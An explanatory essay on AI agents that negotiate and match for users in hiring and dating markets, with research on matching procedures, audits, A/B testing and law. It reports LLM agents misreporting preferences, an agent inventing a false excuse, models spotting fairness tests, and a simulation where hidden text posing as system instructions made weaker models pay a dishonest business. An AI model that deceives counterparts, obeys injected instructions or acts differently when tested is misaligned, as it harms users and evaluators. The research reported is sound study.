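Giving each side its own agent removes the conflicts that arise when one system holds both sides' private information. The nurse can tell her delegate that she would take $2 an hour less than the advertised wage, and it has no reason to tell the clinic or to weigh her wishes against the hospital's. But Ana and Ben still want different posts from the ones the employers would give them. Who gets their way now depends on the rules of the market, such as which side proposes, how long an offer stays open and which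 vacancies a delegate can see.

A delegate's loyalties may also be divided between its user and its supplier. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A borrowed agent has better access to the platform's data but may steer users towards whatever suits the platform. A user's own agent avoids that problem, but the platform can restrict its access to data, and its maker may have other interests too. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't tell whether an agent has a reason to promote sponsored products or will keep their information private.

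### Free negotiation against fixed procedures

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested both arrangements. Five language-model agents proposed to five others in a job market, a high-school admissions round or a nursery-school allocation. The study used five sets of preferences and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every combination 100 times.

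In the free negotiations, the agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or reject at any point. In one version the system paired them at random each round, and in the other the proposers chose whom to talk to. Under the fixed procedures, each proposer submitted a single ranking, and the procedure did the rest using the other side's known preferences. There were five procedures:

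- Deferred acceptance.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which begins the same way and then cancels claims that only got in the way. For example, an employer may reject one applicant to hold another, and later drop the second one as well.
- The Boston procedure, in which every acceptance is final. An applicant who misses her first choice may find that her second is already full.
- Random serial dictatorship, which draws lots and lets each applicant in turn pick any post that is left, whatever the employers prefer.
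- Top trading cycles, which treats a high place in an employer's ranking as a claim on the post and lets applicants swap claims.

The table shows how often the results were stable and how often they were efficient, meaning no proposer could have done better without another doing worse.

| Arrangement | Stable | Efficient for proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, random partners | at most 60% | at most 46% |
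| Negotiation, chosen partners | mostly below 70% | mostly below 70% |
| Deferred acceptance | at least 86% | not guaranteed |
| Random serial dictatorship | not guaranteed | at least 99% |
| Top trading cycles | not guaranteed | mostly 80–100% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | not guaranteed | mostly 60–100% |

Negotiation sometimes did just as well. When GPT's proposers chose their partners under one set of preferences, 84–93% of the results were efficient, and in three settings at least 99% were stable. But an operator can't know beforehand whether negotiation will work this well for its users' preferences.

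### Why some delegates misreported

The agents nearly always ranked truthfully under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, where a proposer can't gain by lying. They often lied under the Boston procedure, where lying can help, and those that did usually got a better partner.

Under top trading cycles, proposers can never gain by lying either, yet Gemini's rankings were mostly only 70–90% truthful. Gemini was more honest under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, where a lie can sometimes help. GPT showed the opposite pattern. GPT lied more in the job market version than in the school and nursery versions, although the underlying problem was the same.

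Every agent knew the rules and everyone's preferences. Hoshino and colleagues chose this setup because it makes a useful lie as easy as possible to find. Real agents would seldom know that much, so they would have fewer chances to lie successfully.

Under the efficiency-adjusted procedure, some agents misreported their preferences even though this often got them a worse partner, including in cases where a different lie would have worked. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had misunderstood the rules or were trying too hard to be clever. They had also turned off GPT's reasoning setting, and the model might do better with it on. Some agents named the procedure and its best strategy without being told either, so part of their honesty may come from descriptions of the procedure in their training data. That honesty might not carry over to a procedure that nobody has written about.

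People behaved differently in an earlier experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, which used two of the same sets of preferences. About 55% of participants were truthful under deferred acceptance and 70% under the efficiency-adjusted version, while the models averaged 95% and 87%. The models were more truthful than people under both procedures, but they were less truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version, where lying can help, than under deferred acceptance, where it can't. People showed the opposite pattern. An operator that chose its procedure based on how human users behaved may need to reconsider once AI agents act for them.

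These results cover only half of the problem, since the accepting side submitted no rankings of its own. A hospital's AI agent that could estimate everyone's preferences might look for a lie like the one employer b1 told in the three-by-three example, and this experiment does not show how often it would find one.

### Learning whom to approach

Fan and colleagues (September 2026) simulate a marriage market in which agents have no rankings to submit. Each agent meets a random sample of the other side at every turn, and the replies to its own proposals are its only evidence of who is likely to accept. A couple has a 5% chance of becoming permanent in each period, and until then either partner can leave for someone better.

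Experience did little to help the men. When the researchers gave one man at a time the lessons from earlier markets, 11 of the 50 men did better, 13 did worse and 26 saw no change. When all the men had those lessons, average welfare hardly changed and proposals fell by about 4%. A man who knows which women are likely to accept still has to compete with other men who know it too.

Loyal agents can also do a lot of harm to third parties. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, put here on a 100-point scale, two couples each contain one partner who values the match at 60 and one who values it at 99. The two less satisfied partners would value each other at 65, so their agents serve them well by pairing them. They gain 5 points each, and the two people they leave lose 99 each, at least until they find someone else.

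This took about 16,600 proposals among 50 men and 50 women, an average of more than six for each of the 2,500 possible couples. Software can handle that many, but it would be intolerable if a person had to answer them.

The simulation is limited as evidence about people. Its population comes from a 2015 Chinese survey, and the researchers wrote tastes from one experiment on mate choice into the models' instructions. Every simulated person had the same minimum standard and met candidates at random. The welfare scores are the models' own ratings, so they can't show that real couples would be happier.

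### Markets that reward the fastest reply

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants buy meals or building work for customers from AI agents that represent businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse with ordinary search, and increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

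One likely reason is that the assistants were too quick to accept. They took the first offer 60–100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. In a market like this, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving what it sells. A nurse whose AI assistant behaved this way could end up at whichever clinic's software replied first.

Deferred acceptance would prevent this, because the order in which offers arrive doesn't affect its result. A simpler rule might also help, such as making every delegate wait until a deadline before accepting anything.

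Some businesses in the simulation also tried to trick the assistants. They invented awards, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hid text in their descriptions that looked like system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. These are 2025 models, and the simulation differs from hiring because a restaurant can serve many customers, while a hospital with one post can hire only one nurse. But the differences between models matter for any market in which some users have better agents than others.

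### Whether people notice that their agent is weaker

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this arrangement with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then traded for them with a budget of $100 per person, and the employees could not intervene. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

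Anthropic ran three more versions of the market alongside this one. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

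People didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced, they rated the fairness of deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Even among the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed markets and could compare them, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

Anthropic calls the inequality "imperceptible", which is a little too strong. The 17 to 11 split is in the direction we would expect if some people noticed, but with only 28 people, a statistically significant result would have required at least 20 on one side. Even if some did notice, they had seen what happened when a different model represented them. Ordinary users won't have that comparison, so a nurse who accepts $1 an hour less than she could have got will normally never find out.

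The instructions people gave their agents made less difference than the model the agent used. People who told their agents to bargain hard didn't sell significantly more or get significantly better prices when selling or buying. So a user with a weak agent probably can't make up for it by telling the agent to bargain harder.

The gap may well grow if agents' makers sell better performance. Shahidi and colleagues expect some makers to offer a limited free version beside a premium one, and prices could rise with the stakes if extra computing power produces better results. A well-designed procedure would make the gap matter less, but haggling over pay offers no such protection. Under deferred acceptance with applicants proposing, a nurse's agent does best by submitting her true ranking, and a cheap model can do that as well as an expensive one if it has understood what she wants.

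### AI on both sides of hiring

Job applicants and employers are already using AI against each other. Sarah Kessler reported in *The New York Times* in June 2025 that applications through LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI makes each application much less work, but it can't be responsible for the whole increase, since people also apply more when jobs are scarce.

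In the earlier example, applying to the hospital was worth 2 to the nurse but took effort equal to 5 on the same scale, so she didn't apply. If her delegate cuts that effort to 0.1, she should apply, and so should all the other nurses. Suppose 200 apply and the recruiters can read only 40 applications, chosen at random. Her chance of success falls from 0.02 to 0.004, which makes applying worth 0.4. That still exceeds the effort of 0.1, so the nurses keep applying even though most applications go unread.

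The hospital loses information as well, because an application that took her delegate four seconds doesn't show that the nurse is seriously interested.

Employers respond by having AI read the applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the quality is similar. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. An applicant could therefore gain an advantage by guessing which model the hospital uses, even though the guess has no bearing on their ability as a nurse. Hiding who wrote a résumé won't help, because the model responds to the style. The employer could have a second model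 rewrite every résumé in the same plain format before the first one reads it, though the rewriting might introduce errors.

The evidence on interviews is more favourable to AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel ran a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The jobs were entry-level customer-service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions supplied the AI interviewer. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to the AI, a human recruiter or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, using the interview and a standardised test.

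The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. All three figures are shares of all applicants, and retention rose no more than starts did, so people who began work after an AI interview were about as likely as other recruits to still be there after 30 days. The AI seems to have helped the firm find a larger number of acceptable recruits.

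The gain to applicants as a group is less certain. If the number of vacancies was fixed, some of the extra offers to people interviewed by AI may have come at the expense of people interviewed by humans. About 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review the notes, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had the choice picked the AI.

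In this experiment, a person answered the AI's questions. If the nurse's delegate had answered for her, the recruiters would have learned how good her delegate was at interviews. An employer that wants to know about the nurse has to insist on hearing from her at some stage, and it would be fair for her to ask to hear from a person at the hospital.

### What a delegate owes the other side

A delegate acts for its user, but that doesn't entitle it to deceive others. Anthropic's rule for Claude is that it may withhold information in a negotiation but should basically never lie, which is a sensible minimum for any delegate.

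Deciding what a delegate may withhold is harder. One useful test is whether a fact affects how good the match is for the other side, or only how the two sides divide the gains. The lowest wage the nurse would accept affects only how the gains are divided, so her delegate can refuse to reveal it. Her lack of intensive-care experience affects how good the match is, and if the post requires that experience, her delegate should disclose the lack before anyone arranges an interview. Maya's delegate should tell a man's delegate that she wants children before the two of them spend three evenings together. A delegate should also make clear that it is an AI and whom it represents.

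The test has exceptions. A disability or a pregnancy may affect an employer's costs, but the law often forbids the employer from acting on it, and the nurse should decide whether to mention it. Someone who has left a violent partner may not want a delegate to explain why she moved. The delegate should ask its user about such facts in advance, because it won't have time during a negotiation.

Declining to answer protects the lowest wage the nurse would accept as well as a lie would, provided her delegate declines every time, so that its silence reveals nothing. That is one reply to users who want an advocate and object that they will lose if the hospital's delegate bluffs and theirs doesn't. Another is that the nurse can lose the job later over a false claim. A single model may also represent many thousands of people, so once employers catch it lying for a few, they have reason to distrust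 it when it tells the truth for the rest.

A delegate can say false things without anyone wanting it to. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic thinks Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, but an invented year of experience on a nurse's application could put patients at risk and lose her the job. Delegates shouldn't be the only source for facts this important. The hospital can, for example, check her licence with the nursing register.

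Whether a delegate may rank options strategically is a subtler question, because a ranking isn't clearly a statement of fact. Under the Boston procedure, a parent who ranks a safe school first instead of their favorite is responding sensibly to a bad rule, and a delegate that refused to do the same would let its user down. I would blame the operator more than the delegate, because the operator could have chosen a procedure that doesn't penalize honest rankings.

 

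### New market designs and the risk of congestion

Shahidi and colleagues make the best case for delegates as part of a new kind of market. Their title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets, such as finding partners and agreeing terms, explain much of how economies are organised. AI agents could make many of those costs very small.

Deferred acceptance is their main example in matching. Job sites and dating apps rarely use it because people don't want to rank thousands of strangers. A delegate could interview its user, notice patterns in her choices and produce the ranking for her. This could make stable matching practical in markets that have so far relied on lists of recommendations.

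This would also relieve much of the congestion. When 200 nurses' delegates submit rankings to one procedure, a computer handles the applications and rejections, and no recruiter has to read them. Delegates therefore make a central procedure easier to run. They also make it more necessary, because without one they could send separate applications to every employer and cause the flood described above.

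The argument has two weak points. First, the rankings may be inaccurate. Shahidi and colleagues accept that small errors can build up when people care about many things at once, and the speed-dating studies suggest that an interview may reveal little about whom somebody will like. Second, complete rankings remove the protection that short lists give in the residency match, so a market of agents that rank everyone could revive the dispute over which side should propose.

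Where a central procedure isn't practical, Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for, or limit, actions that used to take effort. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for each visit. A fee of $2 per application would discourage pointless ones, but it would fall hardest on people who are out of work. A limit of ten applications a week would apply equally to everyone, and it would make an application a sign of real interest again. Either rule requires the platform to verify that each delegate represents a different person. Otherwise, one nurse could send out twenty delegates, which would also get her twenty tickets in a random serial dictatorship.

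A hiring market could combine the two approaches. Delegates would search all the vacancies and suggest ten interviews for each nurse. After the nurses and recruiters met, both sides would submit rankings to a deferred acceptance algorithm. This resembles the medical residency match, with software doing the early searching. It would keep the rankings short and base them on real meetings, though a nurse whose delegate chose the wrong ten hospitals would still lose out.

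## Training and auditing an AI matchmaker

Operators rarely decide outright whether to favour nurses or hospitals. They choose a training label, meaning the outcome that the model learns to predict, and that choice often settles the question. Suppose a job site has shown each of three vacancies to nurses 1,000 times:

| Out of 1,000 views | Hospital | Care home | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 300 | 150 | 120 |
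| Applications | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Replies from the employer | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Hires | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Nurses still there after a year | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A model trained on clicks or applications ranks the hospital first. Training on replies or hires favours the care home, and training on retention favours the clinic. Clicks mostly reflect what nurses want, while replies mostly reflect what employers want. Hires and retention need both sides to agree, but they are rare, and retention takes a year to measure. Retention can also mislead, because a nurse may stay in a bad job for lack of a better one. The site could ask her and her manager after three months whether each is happy with the match. Meanwhile, it can learn general patterns from the plentiful data on early steps and use the few later outcomes to correct them.

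Field evidence from Timee, a Japanese platform for one-day jobs, shows how an early measure can mislead. Workers mark job listings as favourites and get a notification when a new shift opens. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) found that recommending the listings workers were most likely to mark sent them to popular ones that seldom had shifts. In a simulation based on Timee's data, 57.6% of active job seekers found work in each round under this rule. Limiting how often each listing could appear, based on its recent postings and unfilled shifts, raised the figure to 70.0%.

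Timee then tried the new system for a month in one prefecture, Aomori. Matches rose compared with neighbouring Iwate, but the number of favourites hardly changed, so an operator that tracked only favourites would have missed the improvement. The share of shifts filled did not detectably change either, though favourite lists build up slowly and a month may have been too short to show an effect.

### Whose feedback counts

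The two sides also supply very different amounts of feedback. A nurse may click on forty vacancies in an evening, while a busy recruiter leaves 190 applications unopened. Training can easily count an unread application as a rejection. On a dating app that caps free users' likes, subscribers produce more training examples, so the model may learn their tastes better even if nobody designed it to favour them.

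An operator can reduce this imbalance by weighting each person equally in training, rather than each click. It should also ask both the people who received recommendations and the people who were recommended whether the contact was welcome.

### Correcting for past popularity

Past data contain many more observations of popular users, because earlier versions of the system showed them more often. One remedy, inverse propensity weighting, divides each recorded outcome by the chance that the system would show that pair. Suppose there are 100 recruiters:

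| | Recruiters who saw her | Recruiters who accepted | Estimate if all 100 saw her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular nurse | 80 | 24 | 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 |
| Less visible nurse | 10 | 4 | 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 |

The popular nurse looks six times as desirable by raw counts, but she ranks second by the weighted estimate. That estimate is less reliable for the other nurse, since one fewer acceptance would lower hers from 40 to 30. The calculation also assumes that the ten recruiters were typical. If the system picked them because they seemed likely to want her, the calculation needs a separate display probability for each pair.

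In *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching*, Kawamura, Udagawa and Tateno (2025) adapt this method to pairs of users. They divide by the sum of the weights and cap each weight at 50, so that a few rarely shown pairs can't dominate the training. The table compares their method with a standard reciprocal recommender that ignores the bias. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 for how high a recommender ranks real partners. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone gets equal exposure and close to 1 if one person gets nearly all of it.

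| Data | Accuracy | Users on at least one top-ten list | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 0.299 → 0.307 | 50% → 76% | 0.708 → 0.535 |
| Co-authors in computer science | 0.459 → 0.475 | 42% → 45% | 0.688 → 0.686 |
| Trust between members of a review site | 0.468 → 0.472 | 43% → 45% | 0.695 → 0.679 |

The large gains in exposure appear only in the simulated data, where the researchers had built in the bias. On the real networks the gains are small, and neither network involves dating or hiring. Weighting also can't help a nurse the system never shows to anyone, because there is no outcome to weight. To reach her, the operator has to reserve a small share of recommendations for pairs the model would normally leave out.

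### Constraints that change the result

Operators can add constraints, such as a minimum number of views for every vacancy, but a constraint may not change the results. A promise of 20 views a week has no effect if every clinic already gets 30. An operator that advertises a fairness rule should therefore say how many lists the rule changed.

Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, proposes a requirement that protects individuals: nobody should get a worse list than they could have, given everyone else's lists. The method works in rounds:

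1. Start with any set of lists for the nurses.
2. Work out each nurse's chance of coming first, second and so on among each employer's applicants.
3. Re-sort each nurse's list by her chance of a match with each employer, including the chance that it reads her application.
4. Repeat until the lists stop changing. If they start going round in circles, keep the set with the most expected matches.

Suppose a nurse would apply to the hospital with probability 0.9 and to the clinic with probability 0.5. If every nurse's list starts with the hospital, her chance of success if she applies might be 0.05 there and 0.4 at the clinic. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the hospital a score of 0.045 and the clinic 0.20, so the clinic goes first on her list. Once other nurses' lists change too, fewer of them apply to the hospital. If her chance there rises to 0.3, the hospital scores 0.27 and returns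 to the top.

In Tomita's simulations, only about 10% of candidates could have gained from a different list. The method took seconds, while two others took over ten hours. On preferences estimated from a dating platform, with about 1,000 people on each side, it produced over 10% more simulated matches than the other fast methods. But the guarantee covers only the side that makes the first approach, so the hospital has no similar protection. The method also doesn't account for the time the hospital's recruiters spend reading.

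### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

Before launching a change, an operator usually runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random half of users and compares the halves. This works badly when the two halves compete for the same partners.

Suppose 200 nurses compete for 60 posts, and every post gets filled. The site tests a "strong match" label on 100 of the nurses. Employers then hire two labelled nurses for every unlabelled one.

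| | Labelled nurses hired | Unlabelled nurses hired |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | – | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| During the test | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| After a full launch | 60 of 200 (30%) | – |

In the test, the label appears to double a nurse's chances, but after a full launch nobody's chances have improved, because the labelled nurses' gains in the test came entirely at the expense of unlabelled nurses. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) cites earlier studies in which this kind of error was as large as the true effect.

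The error can also hide a benefit. If a new system sends half the nurses to clinics that need staff, the other half face less competition at the hospital, so both groups do better and the difference between them shrinks. The groups can also affect each other through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which both versions learn from everyone's behaviour, so each version's recommendations improve or worsen the other's performance.

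### Randomising both sides, regions or time

*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (Johari, Li and Liskovich, 2020) proposes randomising both sides. In the example, the site would also pick half the employers at random, and a label would appear only if the nurse and the employer were both in the test groups.

| | Hires from the labelled group | Hires from the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
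| Employers who see labels | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Employers who don't | 15 | 15 | 30 |

The totals correctly show that labels don't increase hiring. The four cells also show that the unlabelled group gets fewer jobs from employers who see the labels.

But the operator still has to choose the right comparison. The top-left cell covers a quarter of all possible pairs and contains a third of the hires. Comparing its hiring rate with that of the other three cells would suggest that labels raise hiring by half. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, prove that in their market model this comparison overstates the effect of a small change. Their own method understates it. That method adds up results for each listing, as the totals here do for each employer. An operator that calculates both gets a rough range. Their method has the smaller error unless leaving without a booking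 is more than about twice as attractive as the platform's options. Leaving may be that attractive on dating apps, where many people browse without writing to anyone.

Another approach is to isolate the test, so that nurses with the new version can meet only employers who also have it. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of isolation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by varying only how much of the catalogue viewers could see. Cutting it from 70% of creators to 10% reduced the time people spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large. Growth doesn't remove this loss if a few exceptional items matter far more than the rest. The same is probably true of dating, where sealing off 90% of users usually hides a person's best match.

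Timee avoided the problem by changing the algorithm for a whole region, as CoupLink did. The weakness of this approach is that it compares few regions. With one treated prefecture and one for comparison, researchers could mistake the effect of a new warehouse in Aomori for an improvement in the algorithm.

Platforms can also switch all users between versions of the matchmaker, often every hour. This works better for taxi rides than for hiring, where an application sent this week may lead to a job next month.

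Central assignment needs yet another experimental design, because an operator can't carry out two complete matching plans at once. Wang (2026), in *Experimental Design for Matching*, points out that if the operator tosses one coin to choose between the plans, adding participants doesn't generally make the result more precise. Wang instead breaks the differences between the plans into separate chains and loops of people, and randomises along each one. If Ana and Ben swap employers in the new plan, then Ana, Ben and their two employers form one loop. This allows many small experiments in one market but can leave some people without a partner during the test, which a kidney exchange could hardly accept.

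### An audit of one hiring platform

An operator can run an experiment to learn whether a change works, but an outsider may want to know whom the existing system serves. Suppose a job site has 10,000 nurses and 1,000 vacancies. Employers pay per click and can buy promotion, and the home page promises nurses "the jobs that suit you best". An outsider could audit the site with five checks.

The first audit compares each side's results with the best that side could get. The auditor reruns the matching with different rankings and estimates how nurses and employers would rate their matches on a 100-point scale six months later.

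| Ranking | Average for nurses | Average for employers |
|---|---|---|
| Best for nurses | 60 | 40 |
| Best for employers | 35 | 70 |
| The site's current ranking | 42 | 66 |
| An alternative that the auditor tries | 52 | 61 |

Nurses could gain up to 25 points from the choice of ranking. The current ranking gives them 7 of these, or 28%, and gives employers 26 of a possible 30, or 87%. The alternative gives nurses 68% and employers 70%. Changing either side's scale or zero point wouldn't affect these percentages, but they do depend on the estimates, which the auditor should test on some randomly chosen pairs.

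Averages can hide people who do badly, so the auditor should also calculate Tomita's measure for each nurse, which is how many more matches she could expect from her best possible list if everyone else's list stayed the same.

The second check is how exposure is distributed across vacancies. Suppose 50 vacancies fill 60% of the places on the first pages of results and receive 120 applications each, while 300 vacancies receive none. The site is overloading some employers and neglecting others, even if the average vacancy gets a reasonable number of applications.

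For the third, the auditor submits 2,000 pairs of profiles that differ in one trait, such as a name that suggests the nurse is Black or white. The two versions get the same result in 1,900 pairs. In 64, only the white version reaches the recruiters' first page, and in 36 only the Black version does. The gap is 28 in 2,000, or 1.4 percentage points. If the trait made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The auditor should repeat the test with other traits, such as an employment gap.

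The fourth check compares paying and non-paying users. In a test copy of the site, promoted vacancies appear third on average and identical unpromoted ones fourteenth. Employers paid for that higher placement, and it is fair if the site labels the promotion. But if 8% of applications to unpromoted vacancies lead to an interview, compared with 3% for promoted ones, paid placement is leading nurses to spend time on applications that are less likely to succeed. The auditor should also measure how long the site takes to show paying and non-paying employers equally suitable nurses, since an operator could create a delay and then charge employers to avoid it.

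Finally, the auditor compares the objective in the code with the promise on the home page. The site ranks vacancies by the predicted chance of a click multiplied by the price per click, so the promise is false regardless of the other checks' results. If the site ranked vacancies by its own suitability scores, only four of the ten on a typical first page would remain there.

An outsider with test accounts could run the paired test and part of the exposure check. The rest of the audit requires logs, predictions and code that only the operator has. Using a test copy of the system is also better than using live accounts, because fake applications waste real recruiters' time.

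### Tests of language models that screen résumés

Researchers have run many paired tests on language models that read job applications. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models decide whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The researchers also tested thirteen of the models with male and female names. Positive numbers below are percentage-point advantages for white or male names.

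| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | no clear gap | no clear gap |

Every model from 2024 onwards either favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no clear racial gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one of their models dates from 2023. Even a two-point gap across 100,000 applications from each group means 2,000 fewer interviews for one of them.

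Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the versions also differed in wording, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". On 300 résumés with otherwise identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised estimates in three of four models playing a recruiter, but in only one of four playing the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

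A third audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found almost no difference in how models treated racial groups. Vohra and Ravikiran sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Being first on the list mattered at least as much as race.

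These results differ partly because the studies tested different tasks. A model may favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when suggesting a salary. Studies also signal identity in different ways. A name alone is a weaker cue than a name with pronouns and club memberships. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions.

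Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models always ranked the four equally and, when asked, usually identified the request as a fairness test. This doesn't prove that the ties masked a preference, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby. But such an obvious test reveals little. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to be unbiased stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates.

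An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for the same model. It needs to test its own prompts on the kind of applications it receives, and test again whenever the supplier changes the model.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires such tests for some hiring tools. New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool to choose among applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and give applicants notice. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

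impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.90. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't cover age or disability, two of the grounds in Mobley's case. It also covers only people who have already applied for a particular job, which leaves out a job site's recommendations.

Compliance has been poor, or at least hard to see. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but employers largely decide for themselves whether they do. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.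 The agency now has more money and staff, and in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement generally.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, including those that target job advertisements or filter applications. Their makers will have to check training data for bias, document and log how the system works, and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

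The EU's Digital Services Act already applies to dating apps and job sites, except those run by small firms. The services it covers must state in their terms which factors matter most in their recommendations and why, and explain any options users have to change those factors. The largest platforms, including LinkedIn, must also undergo an independent audit every year and offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling.

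In the United States, Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, and has required them to tell applicants when they use it. California's regulations of October 2025 apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. State regulators are now looking at these tools more closely, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans only intentional discrimination by AI, and unequal results alone don't prove intent.

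The employment rules compare groups of applicants with each other, not with employers. If a job site changed its ranking to suit employers and halved every nurse's chances, the selection rates in the New York example would fall from 40% and 36% to 20% and 18%, but the impact ratio would still be 0.90.

The Digital Services Act comes closer, because a site that ranks by price per click should have to disclose that price affects the ranking, though not how much nurses lose as a result. Consumer-protection law could apply to the invented site's false promise to nurses, but a site that promised them nothing could keep the same ranking.
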